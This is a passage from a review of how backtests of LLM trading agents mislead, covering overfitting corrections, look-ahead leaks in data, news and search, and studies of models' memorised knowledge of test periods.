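6. Compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner lands in the lower half of the field.
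7. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks from 16. The share of cases with λ at or below zero is the estimate.

If the winner among 12 configurations ranks fourth from last in the test half, then ω = 4/13 and λ = −0.81, so that split counts as a case of overfitting.

Bailey and colleagues tried this on 1,000 days of random prices. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and the direction of the bet. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. But the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the random prices, the best ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. It would be hard to tell from the Sharpe ratios alone which search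 had found a real pattern.

The method compares ranks, so a winner can consistently outrank other poor configurations and still lose money. If all the configurations are equally skilled, the winner's rank will vary by chance and the estimate will be high even though nothing is wrong. Builders can also bias the result by leaving out failed configurations or by adding very weak ones that make the winner look consistent.

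### Why published tables aren't enough

A reader who wants to apply these corrections to a published trading team will usually find a table of average returns and Sharpe ratios, perhaps with a few rows for versions that lack a component. The deflated ratio needs more than that:

- the length, skewness and kurtosis of the winner's return series
- the spread of Sharpe ratios over every configuration that the builders could have chosen, including abandoned ones
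- the number of independent trials to which those configurations amount

Cross-validation needs the daily returns of every configuration on the same dates. Nobody can reconstruct these from averages, because many different sequences of daily returns can produce a total return of 20%.

Even builders with complete records have to decide how many trials to count. The 12 configurations above may share a model, a news feed and a list of stocks, so their trades may be nearly the same. If changing the prompt made no difference and only the memory setting mattered, the 12 configurations would amount to three independent trials, and the best of them would average a ratio of 1.7 over 60 days instead of 3.4. Entering 12 in the formula would then set too strict a standard. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with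 principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of series.

The count also depends on how the builders choose. If they run each of the 12 configurations five times, they choose among 12 candidates when they compare the averages and 60 when they report the best single run, though the five runs of one configuration will resemble each other. Testing one configuration on ten stocks doesn't in itself create ten trials, but picking the stocks with the best results afterwards adds to the selection.

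Cross-validation often selects a strategy on later months and tests it on earlier ones, which causes a further problem when agents learn. A fixed trading rule can be replayed in any month, but FinCon rewrites its agents' prompts after each training pass. Xu and colleagues object to replaying a prompt on months that came before the feedback that shaped it.

Short, expensive backtests make all this harder. If a 60-day test were split into sixteen blocks, each block would be less than four days long. Properly comparing 100 configurations over 1,000 days involves 100,000 decisions, which would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the prices Nguyen and Pham estimate for a seven-agent team.

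### An agent that keeps count

An agent that searches for strategies by itself may run dozens of backtests before anyone sees a result. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) records all of them. Its model assembles trading rules from a menu of approved parts, such as a stock's return over the past 252 days, rather than trading day by day or debating with other agents. An ordinary program runs the backtests. Every candidate rule has to go through that program, so failed attempts are recorded too, and the system uses the number of trials and the spread of their results to deflate the final result.

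In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 rules for trading large American stocks. It could see results only for 2017 to 2021. Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test and charged commissions, spreads, price impact and the cost of borrowing stocks to sell short. Ninety-nine of the rules were valid, and three reference strategies brought the total to 102.

The best rule bet against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, well above the 1.15 from holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, which gave the rule a deflated ratio of 0.86, too low to pass. In the final test, its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in four years, while holding all the stocks equally earned 40.8%.

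The deflated ratio of 0.86 depends heavily on the number of independent trials assumed. Many of the 99 rules were variations on the same ideas, and they used only 22 distinct combinations of signals. If 22 were the right number, with the same spread of results, the ratio would rise to about 0.96 and the rule would pass. The rule's later collapse suggests that counting all 99 rules gave the better answer here, but one case isn't enough to show how trials should be counted in general. The probability of overfitting was only 1%, because the rule kept its rank among mostly losing rules.

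No other search did better. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 80 valid rules from 100 attempts, and its best one lost 29% in the final test. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all found rules that gained between 26% and 33% in the final test, but these rules earned less than equal holdings and had deflated ratios of at most 0.29.

Gencay ran a further search on 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, with a final test from 2017 to 2025. Before that test began, the estimated probability of overfitting was 80%, and the agent's best rule then lost 21%. Two passive portfolios, an S&P 500 fund and an equal holding of all 39 funds, passed the final test, meaning that the 95% range for each one's Sharpe ratio lay entirely above zero. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same nine years but didn't pass.

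These failures are weaker evidence against the agents than they first appear. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to stand two standard errors above zero, so a four-year test will reject most strategies of moderate skill. Even holding the S&P 500 fund from 2022 to 2025 gave a ratio of 0.67, only 1.3 standard errors above zero. It is more damaging that the agents' rules earned less than doing nothing. However, the agents worked without news or company accounts, and the main model is several generations old. Gencay also biased the test in the agents' favour by starting from a list of companies that are large today. And the record can't include other people's earlier searches. A model trained on accounts of successful strategies starts with the winners of decades of human trial and error, but the system counts its first proposal as trial number one.

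Under Gencay's method, builders can easily keep the bar low by fixing one configuration before the test and reporting its result whatever happens. *N* is then 1, and there is no selection to correct for. Gencay tested a rule-based system from the author's own trading this way. It had made 34% on gold from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025 while gold gained 257%.

In the study, a strategy that used the next day's return easily passed the deflation test. Gencay built it on a planted signal that the agent itself could never select. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the final test, and its deflated ratio was 1.00. The correction assumes that each backtest used only information available at the time, and testing on held-back years doesn't reveal a leak that is also present in those years.

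## Experiments on leaks through data and code

Statistical tests missed Gencay's planted signal, so researchers looking for such a leak have to examine the test's data, tools, memory store and code. Look-ahead leakage through any of these is a timing leak. A model may also have learned about the test period in training, which is a separate problem that correcting every timestamp won't solve.

### How tomorrow's information gets into a test

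Many timing leaks come from confusing the date that data describes with the date it became available. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) calls these the reference time and the availability. For example, investors might not see a company's accounts for January to March until 28 April. A backtest that files the accounts under 31 March lets its agents read them four weeks early. If the company corrects the accounts in September and the database keeps only the latest version, an agent trading in May will see the corrected figures.

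News causes the same problem on a scale of hours. Backtests often match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 goes in the same row as that day's 16:00 closing price. An agent making its decision at the close can therefore read news that had not yet been published.

Leaks are harder to prevent when agents search the web. Builders usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the simulated date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this date filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. They searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and a language model rated how much each page revealed about later events. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one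 revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ratings on about three quarters of a sample of 134 pages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Some pages had an old publication date but newer text, such as a database of missile launches that was dated 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with current headlines in a sidebar, or pages that gave a false date for their last update. A page could also leak information by omission. For example, a reader can infer from a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war that there was none. The order of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that results for "jan 6", restricted to articles from before 2020, seemed to reflect the attack on the US Capitol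 in January 2021.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how such pages affect a forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer, a model scored 0.242 with the clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. It did no better with clean pages than with no pages, so the whole improvement came from the leak. The questions weren't about stocks, but a trading team's news analyst might well use the same search engines.

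*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that guards against leaks in four ways. It filters searches by date, has a language model screen the results, limits the dates that other tools can return, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored copies of the web with reliable dates.

An agent's memory can also leak future information. Suppose a team trades through 2022, notes that it sold an oil company too early, and then starts again from January without clearing its memory. It would then be trading with information about later prices. Xu and colleagues therefore want builders to check both when an agent wrote each note and when an agent reads it again. FinCon deliberately carries lessons back in time by going through its training months repeatedly, but this is legitimate because its reported returns come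 from later months.

Finally, the simulator may fill an order at the same closing price the agent used to decide on that order, as in the earlier example of a fill at Tuesday's close.

### Some errors matter far more than others

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured several of these errors by changing one rule of a clean backtest at a time and keeping everything else the same. The clean backtest chose stocks after the close and bought them at the next day's open. They tested six kinds of forecasting model on American and Chinese stocks, with yearly tests from 2016 to 2024. The models used only daily prices and trading volumes, and none was a language-model agent.

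The clean backtests had Sharpe ratios between −0.20 and 0.93. In one variant, the models chose stocks using the whole day's prices and bought at that morning's open. This added between 4.3 and 26.2 to the ratio. Another variant replaced averages of past days with averages centred on the decision day, which included later days. This added between 4.7 and 21.8 to the ratio for the five models that learned from such averages, and nothing for a fixed rule that didn't use them.

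Filling orders at the closing price that the models had just been given changed the ratio by at most half a point in either direction. The effect was probably small because the models had no information about the coming night, and a closing price alone contains little information about how the stock will open the next day. Buying at the close instead of the next open therefore brings no systematic gain. The same error could matter much more if the agent's input also includes the evening's news.

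### A benchmark that replays news by the minute

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, was designed to exclude the evening's news. It covers three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from 2 January to 11 November 2026. The rules already described (56 stocks, a decision after every fifth close, fills at the next open) apply in all three.

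The benchmark uses a headline for a decision only if it was published strictly before the close, which is at 16:00 New York time on most days and at 13:00 on a few. When a timestamp is doubtful, the benchmark shows the headline late rather than early. For instance, it treats an item with a date but no time as published at the end of that day.

Wang did 91 runs with six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, ranging from a small open Llama model to mid-size commercial ones. Each run used a single agent that made one model call per decision, without tools or a long memory. The results can therefore show how a test goes wrong, but they are not direct evidence of whether teams trade well.

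Before testing any agent, Wang showed the effect of news timing with a simple rule. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date and trades priced from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades in 2026. With headlines replayed at their publication times and trades starting at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

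The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second. If each of those headlines produced one trade, the other 266 trades under the first method lost about 15 basis points on average, so the leak accounts for more than the rule's entire profit.

Companies often release their results in the evening, so earnings news is especially prone to this leak. Of the headlines that reported new facts about earnings, 39% came out after the market closed, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. When Wang matched news to prices by date and measured returns from the close, stocks appeared to fall by 0.79% relative to the S&P 500 fund over the day after bad earnings news. The fall was 0.08%, which is indistinguishable from zero, when Wang used publication times and measured from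 the next open.

### Early headlines did not help the agents

Wang tested whether agents make more money, as one would expect, when they can read later news. The test used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all three periods, with three runs each. In a second set of runs, the agents also saw headlines published between the close and midnight on the decision day. Everything else stayed the same, including the fill at the next open.

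The early headlines didn't raise returns. Over 18 pairs of runs, the agents with the leak earned 1.4 percentage points less on average than those without it, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9. A gain of a point or two is possible, but a large one is unlikely. The leak made the agents' trading riskier. Their worst five-day loss was larger in 17 of the 18 pairs, by 1.1 points on average.

The fill price explains much of this. By the time the market opened, other traders had read the same headlines and the price had moved. Wang rescored the decisions from the previous close to see what a less careful simulator would have reported. In stocks with after-close headlines, the agents' choices then beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.53% over five days, compared with 0.00% when scored from the open. The 0.53% could be chance, since its t-statistic was only 1.5.

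So the simple rule made its false profit from two errors together, early news and fills at the last close. Early news adds little to the return if the agent has to buy at the next open, and a fill at the last close adds little if the model uses only prices. A reader who finds one of these errors in a published backtest can't tell how much it inflated the return without checking for the other.

The agents may also have been poor at using news. The same two models earned about as much without headlines as with them (a difference of −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7). An agent that profited from timely news might gain more from seeing it early. The weekly schedule also limited the leak, because only one evening in five could affect a decision.

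### Replacing the future with random data

Wang's check for leaks relies on a simple idea. If nothing from the future reaches the agent, changing the future can't change what the agent sees. The check works as follows:

1. Save every reply that the model gave during the run.
2. Choose a cut day and replace every price and headline after it with random ones.
3. Replay the saved replies through the altered market, without calling the model again.
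4. Compare everything shown to the agent up to the cut with the original. A single changed character means that the run fails.

To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in the benchmark's code. Each kind went into four recorded runs in each of the three periods, giving 48 cases. Wang first used the software's standard cuts, at 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, and then moved each cut to the nearest day the agent made a decision.

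| Planted leak | Caught with standard cuts | Caught with cuts on decision days |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines joined by calendar date | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Next day's return in the prompt | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times read four hours early | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| One headline in twenty dated three days early | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

All twelve misses were in the 2026 runs, where none of the standard cuts fell on a decision day. Suppose an agent decides after the close on days 10 and 15, and the cut is on day 12. If the agent wrongly sees the evening headlines of day 10, the check misses the leak because those headlines come before the cut and are the same in both versions. The decision on day 15 comes after the cut, so the check doesn't cover it. If the cut is on day 10 instead, that evening's headlines become random and the prompt changes, which reveals the leak. The check raised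 no false alarms on the unaltered code.

This check would still miss some errors. An order filled at the close of day 10 uses a price from before the cut, so randomising later prices wouldn't expose the error. The list of 56 companies also stays the same, so the check wouldn't reveal that Wang drew it up knowing which companies had prospered.

### A formal definition

Fonseca turned the same idea into a mathematical property, borrowing from computer security. A program that handles secrets is safe if changing the secrets never changes what the public sees, which security researchers call non-interference. In a backtest, the future takes the place of the secret. Let *I* and *I′* be two versions of all the data in a test, and write *I* ≈ₜ *I′* if they agree on everything that was available by time *t*. With *D*ₜ as the decision at time *t*, a backtest is free of look-ahead if, for every *t*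 and every such pair,

$$I \approx_t I' \;\Rightarrow\; D_t(I) = D_t(I')$$

Wang's check tests this property at a few chosen times. It compares prompts instead of decisions, which suits language models because they may give different answers to the same prompt.

Fonseca proved that no program can decide, for every possible backtest, whether it leaks future data. The difficulty comes from backtests in which the data determine when other data become available. For example, a backtest could release tomorrow's price today if and only if some other computation has finished. Knowing that this backtest never leaks would require knowing that the computation never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every computation.

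A program can quickly check ordinary backtests, in which a fixed schedule determines when data become available. Fonseca's checker labels each value with the latest time at which any of its inputs became available. An average of a price from 16:00 and a sentiment score from 16:05 gets the label 16:05, so the checker rejects it for a decision at 16:00. Putting a new timestamp on the average doesn't change the label.

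Fonseca compared this checker with other methods on 53 small test programs, 33 of which contained leaks. The checker caught all 33, while a test that altered future data at sampled times, much like Wang's, missed 18. The checker also rejected 15 of the 20 clean programs, including some that subtracted a future value from itself and so didn't depend on it. Fonseca designed the programs to be difficult, so these rates don't show how common leaks are in practice.

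To use the checker, builders would have to describe their backtest in Fonseca's small formal language and supply correct availability times. The checker doesn't verify those times, and it can't examine a model's weights.

### Keeping a record of every input

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, built a test that stores an availability time with every record and withholds the record until then. A company filing becomes available when the American securities regulator accepts it. Economic statistics appear in the version published at the time, without later revisions. News becomes available 30 minutes after publication.

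Each OpenPM run produces a certificate that records whether the run passed the checks for leaks, failed them or the result was inconclusive. OpenPM also saves the prompts and replies, the bid and ask prices behind every trade, and a digital fingerprint of the data. An outsider can trace any reported figure to the run that produced it. *CLQT* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that such certificates cover a run's inputs but don't make it possible to recompute every decision.

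In OpenPM's example system, six analyst agents score up to 50 stocks, and another agent chooses a portfolio for a simulated million dollars. Cai and colleagues tested the system from 2 March to 1 May 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of all the models, and every portfolio-building model they compared received a passing certificate. In one run, the system made about $110,000, of which $104,000 came from Intel shares. The certificate is good evidence that the agents didn't read about Intel's rise in advance, but the profit could still be explained by luck with one stock. Cai and colleagues also refined their prompts on overlapping data, a form of selection that a timing check can't detect. They call their returns upper bounds and write that an audit reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't prove that there are none.

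### Why teams have more places to leak

A single agent like Wang's gets all its information in one prompt, so there is only one place to check for leaks. OpenPM's six analysts each have their own source: price indicators, market conditions, earnings events, news, the codes on company announcements, and passages from annual and quarterly reports. TradingAgents makes more than twenty tool calls per decision, and HedgeAgents gives its analysts a shared memory in addition to their individual ones. If each of six sources independently had a 10% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 47%.

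Leaks in a team are also harder to trace. A news analyst might read a page that was updated a month after the simulated date and report that the company's outlook is weakening. The trader receives a report with the simulated date and can't see where the claim came from. This resembles the relabelling that Fonseca's checker guards against, because later information has been given an earlier date. Checking only the trader's data would miss the leak. A builder could apply Wang's check to a team by saving every agent's replies and tool results, then comparing every agent's prompts. However, the check replaces future data with random data, so the builder would need to control every data source, which isn't possible with the live web.

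Gains from a leak in one role can also be mistaken for benefits of teamwork. Suppose only the news analyst has a leaky search tool. When the builders remove that analyst in an ablation, the team's return falls, and they conclude that the analyst's contribution to the discussion is valuable. A single agent with the same tool might have earned just as much from the leak.

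## Experiments on what the model already remembers

Correct timestamps don't prevent a memory leak, because the leak comes from the model's training. GPT-4o's training data, for example, run to October 2023. When an agent built on it replays January 2023, the model's training data probably included reports that Nvidia's shares soared that year. Wang's check with a randomised future can't detect such a leak, because it changes only the test data, not the model.

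A model's memory can affect its answers even when it doesn't recite a price. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might call the article's tone optimistic, while one that has also read about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. They suggest asking whether hindsight would change a human analyst's answer. It wouldn't if the task were copying a reported figure from a company's accounts, but it would if the task were judging sentiment, identifying risks or making forecasts, which are the main jobs of the analyst agents in a trading team.

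Researchers have studied leaks from the model's memory by asking it what it remembers, comparing its returns before and after its training cutoff, hiding names and dates, or changing the model itself.

### Asking the model directly

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 on every trading day from January 1990 to February 2025, giving it only the date. They also asked it for economic statistics and showed it a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date.

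| What GPT-4o had to recall | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Whether the index rose or fell that day | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |
| Month and year of the headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

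The figures for the period after the cutoff come from far fewer questions, and GPT-4o declined to answer some of them. But the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

GPT-4o remembers the stock prices of large companies much better than those of small ones. For randomly chosen companies in the largest fifth of the market, the month-end prices it recalled for 2014 to 2023 were off by 3.2% on average, and it got the direction of the monthly move right 79.5% of the time. For the smallest fifth, the average error was 15.2%, and it got the direction right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. Trading papers mostly test large, famous companies such as Apple and Tesla, whose prices the model is most likely to remember.

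Many builders tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o whether American economic growth exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. In the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, they told it to use nothing from after 2010. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones, so the instruction did not lower its accuracy. When they repeated the instruction in the question, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right.

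Wang used a similar probe on newer models. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ranking), and it named the right direction 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B, so the size of the risk depends heavily on the model.

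These probes show what a model can recall when asked, but not whether it uses that memory when choosing stocks from a page of prices. Wang also tested this, by asking GPT-5.6 Luna for 20-day forecasts from the same data with and without the companies' names. The score was how often the model gave a higher rank to a stock that rose than to one that fell, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the names lowered the score by 0.047, so the model with the best recall of 2022 forecast no better with the names than without them.

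Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a recall test can prove that a model remembers something but never that it doesn't, because another wording might bring the memory out. They also prove a stronger claim about models told to ignore the future, which is that their answers alone can't show whether they have forecasting skill. Good forecasts may come from skill or from memory, and bad ones may come from a lack of skill or from imitating someone who doesn't know the answer. The proof is sound, but it covers only what someone can learn from those answers. An experiment that changes the dates, the names or the model adds new information, along with new assumptions.

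### Comparing returns before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates returns, they should fall when the model trades a period its training data doesn't cover. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Profit Mirage* on five systems, including TradingAgents, FinCon and FinMem. They left out their own earlier systems, HedgeAgents and QuantAgents. All five systems ran on GPT-4o and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021, which the model's training data covered, and from July to December 2024, which it did not. The market gained 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second.

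Every system did much worse in 2024, with total returns 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem) lower and Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents had been recognising patterns from their training data.

The fall alone doesn't show that, because the market also changed. Two half-years with the same index return can differ in which stocks led, how much prices swung and how well news predicted them, so a strategy that suits one may fail in the other even if the model remembers neither. Builders may also have picked prompts and rules that worked in the earlier years, and this backtest overfitting would cause the same fall. Chance matters too, because a Sharpe ratio over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2. Results from five systems that share a model and trade the same stocks also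 aren't independent.

A better design includes traders that have no memory. Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, ran an open-source agent team called AI Hedge Fund, in which analyst agents (some modelled on famous investors) send signals to a risk manager and a portfolio manager. The team divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Tesla once a month, over the same two half-years. Several fixed rules and a random trader did the same test. The table gives each return minus that of buying and holding the five stocks, in percentage points:

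| Trader | Apr–Sep 2021 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team on Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Team on Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Team on DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Rule: buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Rule: buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Rule: follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

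The random trader couldn't have remembered 2021, yet it lost about 10 points against holding, and so did one of the rules. A fall of that size can therefore happen without memory. The three language models fell by 4 to 11 points more than the worst rule, which suggests that memory played a part. The evidence is weak, though, because a team that rebalances monthly makes only about six decisions in each period.

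Benhenda also ran the team on three commercial models from PiT-Inference, which are meant to know nothing after January 2020, before either test period began. Their results against holding rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 points between the two periods, as one would expect if memory caused the other models' fall. However, PiT-Inference keeps its models private, so outsiders can't check what text went into them. Benhenda lists no affiliation in the paper's main text and doesn't say there whether any tie to the company exists. Until someone independent repeats the test, it is weak support for buying these models. Benhenda also concludes that larger ordinary models suffer more from memory, but the larger Llama model fell less than the smaller one and earned more in 2024.

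Another test can rule out the effects of a changing market by comparing forecasts from the same months. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) estimates how familiar a model is with each text from the probabilities the model gives to the words, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate for the texts it is more familiar with.

Li, Zeng and colleagues ran a different test within one period, January 2022 to June 2023. They altered the news, prices and indicators at 300 moments and counted how often each system's prediction stayed the same. FinMem kept 82% of its predictions, FinCon 71% and TradingAgents 69%. The researchers attribute the lower figures for FinCon and TradingAgents, which are teams, to agents checking each other's work, but FinAgent, a single agent, kept 72%. The test also can't distinguish memory from a habit of buying whatever the data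 show, since an agent with that habit would keep most of its predictions too. Running the same test on months after the cutoff would have shown how common this habit is.

### Hiding names and dates

A model can't easily use what it remembers about Tesla in 2022 if it doesn't know it is trading Tesla in 2022. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), Jeon and Lee describe BlindTrade, a team of agents they built around this idea. They replace the names of S&P 500 companies, and of those companies' subsidiaries and products, with codes. Four agents, each assigned to momentum, news, risk or likely price reversals, then score every stock each day and explain their scores. Another program, trained by trial and error, turns the scores into portfolio weights.

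Models can often identify a company from text that has been anonymized. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, along with 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. It had more trouble with dates, finding the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 8% of large companies' calls in general. Short texts also make identification harder. Given a single masked headline about one of the very largest firms, GPT-4o named the right firm 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the firm with the most headlines. Hiding companies' identities is therefore harder when a team's fundamentals agent reads long documents than when it reads headlines.

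Wang tested how real names and dates affect trading by pairing 43 runs that showed them with 43 that hid them. Each pair used the same model, period and random seed. The blind runs also rescaled every price to start at 100 and masked well-known people and products in the headlines. With names, returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average and market exposure (beta) was 0.21 higher, rising in 38 of the 43 pairs. The models held more stock when they were shown the names but didn't pick better stocks, since the named runs had no more significant alphas than the blind ones.

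That pattern is hard to attribute to memory. Some of the pairs cover the falling market of 2022, and because there were only five exceptions overall, most of those pairs must have had higher exposure too. A model acting on what it remembered of 2022 would have held less. The 2020 crash took a third off the market in 23 trading days, which ought to be recognisable even without dates. Yet in the blind runs the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak and 14% at the bottom, so if the models recognised the crash, they made no good use of it.

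Glasserman and Lin (2023), as described by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, found that forecasts from headlines improved when they hid the companies' names, even in years the model had read about. The likely reason is that general opinions about a company distracted the model from the news. A comparison of named and blind runs therefore combines the effects of memory and distraction. A small difference could mean that the model used little memory, or that memory helped about as much as distraction hurt.

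In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) found similarly mixed effects. They had eleven small open models trade an S&P 500 fund from 2010 to 2020, with and without its name. Hiding the name raised the Sharpe ratio for seven models and lowered it for four. They left the dates in place, so a model could still have worked out which fund it was trading. Hiding the name also weakened the correlation between the models' ranking in this test and their ranking in 2025, after every model's training cutoff. Averaged over groups of seven models, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.55.

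The company Everesteer hides its data more thoroughly. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) describe a test on its own platform in which agents see futures contracts without names or dates, each reduced to 178 features sorted into ten levels. The agents write programs that predict returns, then stake virtual money on the predictions. No agent beat the platform's benchmark model in the controlled experiments. The test had no version with names, so it can't show how much memory would have added. Bencsik and colleagues also did not check whether an agent could recognise a period from its features.

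Some of the agents also leaked future information into their own tests, which hiding the names did not prevent. They tested their programs on randomly chosen days, although the returns on neighbouring days overlapped almost completely. Of 28 such runs, 26 overstated the correlation between predictions and outcomes by more than 0.2, when typical true correlations were only about 0.1.

### Changing the model

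The most direct experiment would compare two copies of one model, only one of which was trained on text about the test period. Li, Zeng and colleagues came close by further training two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022. They then tested the models on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2% for Qwen and from 54.7% to 76.5% for Llama, while accuracy on data that neither had seen fell by about a fifth. This is the clearest demonstration that training on data about a period improves a model's results on it. The size of the gain is less informative about ordinary models, because stock prices are a tiny part of the text they are trained on.

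Removing memories is harder. Li, Wang and Ma try to suppress them while the model writes, with a method called FinCAD. A language model gives every possible next word a score and usually picks a word with a high one. FinCAD computes the scores twice, once from the full trading prompt and once from a prompt without market data that is meant to bring out what the model remembers. It then combines them:

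$$\text{final score} = (1+c)\times\text{score with data} \;-\; c\times\text{score from memory}$$

Suppose the full prompt gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, while the memory prompt gives them 3 and 0. If *c* is 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, and the chance of "buy" drops from 73% to 50%. FinCAD sets *c* by prompting the model to say whether the stock went up or down after the date in question. If the model is no more confident than it usually is about that stock, *c* is zero. This is meant to subtract only memories of particular dates and keep general beliefs, such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

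Li and colleagues tested five models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon, trading each stock separately from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD lowered final portfolio values by an average of 67.1% for Starling-7B, the largest cut for any model. The average cut was 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the final value rose by 26.5%, mostly because of Apple. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, FinCAD didn't change Phi-4's results and raised Qwen's final values by 1.8%, which suggests that for these two models it mainly affects trading on remembered dates.

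The 67.1% cut is a poor estimate of how much memory had inflated the returns, because some of it may come from damage to the model's reasoning. For each model, a program searched for the wording that best brought out memories, and the wording it chose for Starling asks how a takeover would affect the stock market. Starling also lost half its final value on smaller companies. Models generally remember these companies less well, yet FinCAD subtracted slightly more for them than for the giants.

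The results for Qwen also suggest that FinCAD may have cut returns by making the agent hold less of a rising stock. Qwen's ordinary agent, trading Nvidia, turned $100,000 into $1.09 million, and FinCAD reduced that to $237,000. But simply holding Nvidia would have made $1.38 million, and the ordinary agent made less than holding did on all five stocks. An agent that could trade every day and accurately recall later prices should have easily beaten holding. Li and colleagues warn against reading the cuts as an exact measure of contamination. They used only price data and ran each condition once. The method also needs the model's internal scores, so it can't be applied as it stands to commercial models that return only text.

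The cleanest remedy is to use a model trained from the start only on text from before the test period. Benhenda lists several, including Time Machine GPT, DatedGPT and ChronoGPT, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model whose training text ends in 2015 has no memory of 2016 to suppress. However, each test date needs its own model, and earlier cutoffs leave less text to learn from. Swapping such a model into a team also changes the team being tested, so a lower return could come from either a weaker model or the missing memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend using either these models or tests on days after the model's training cutoff.

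### Why the estimates differ so much

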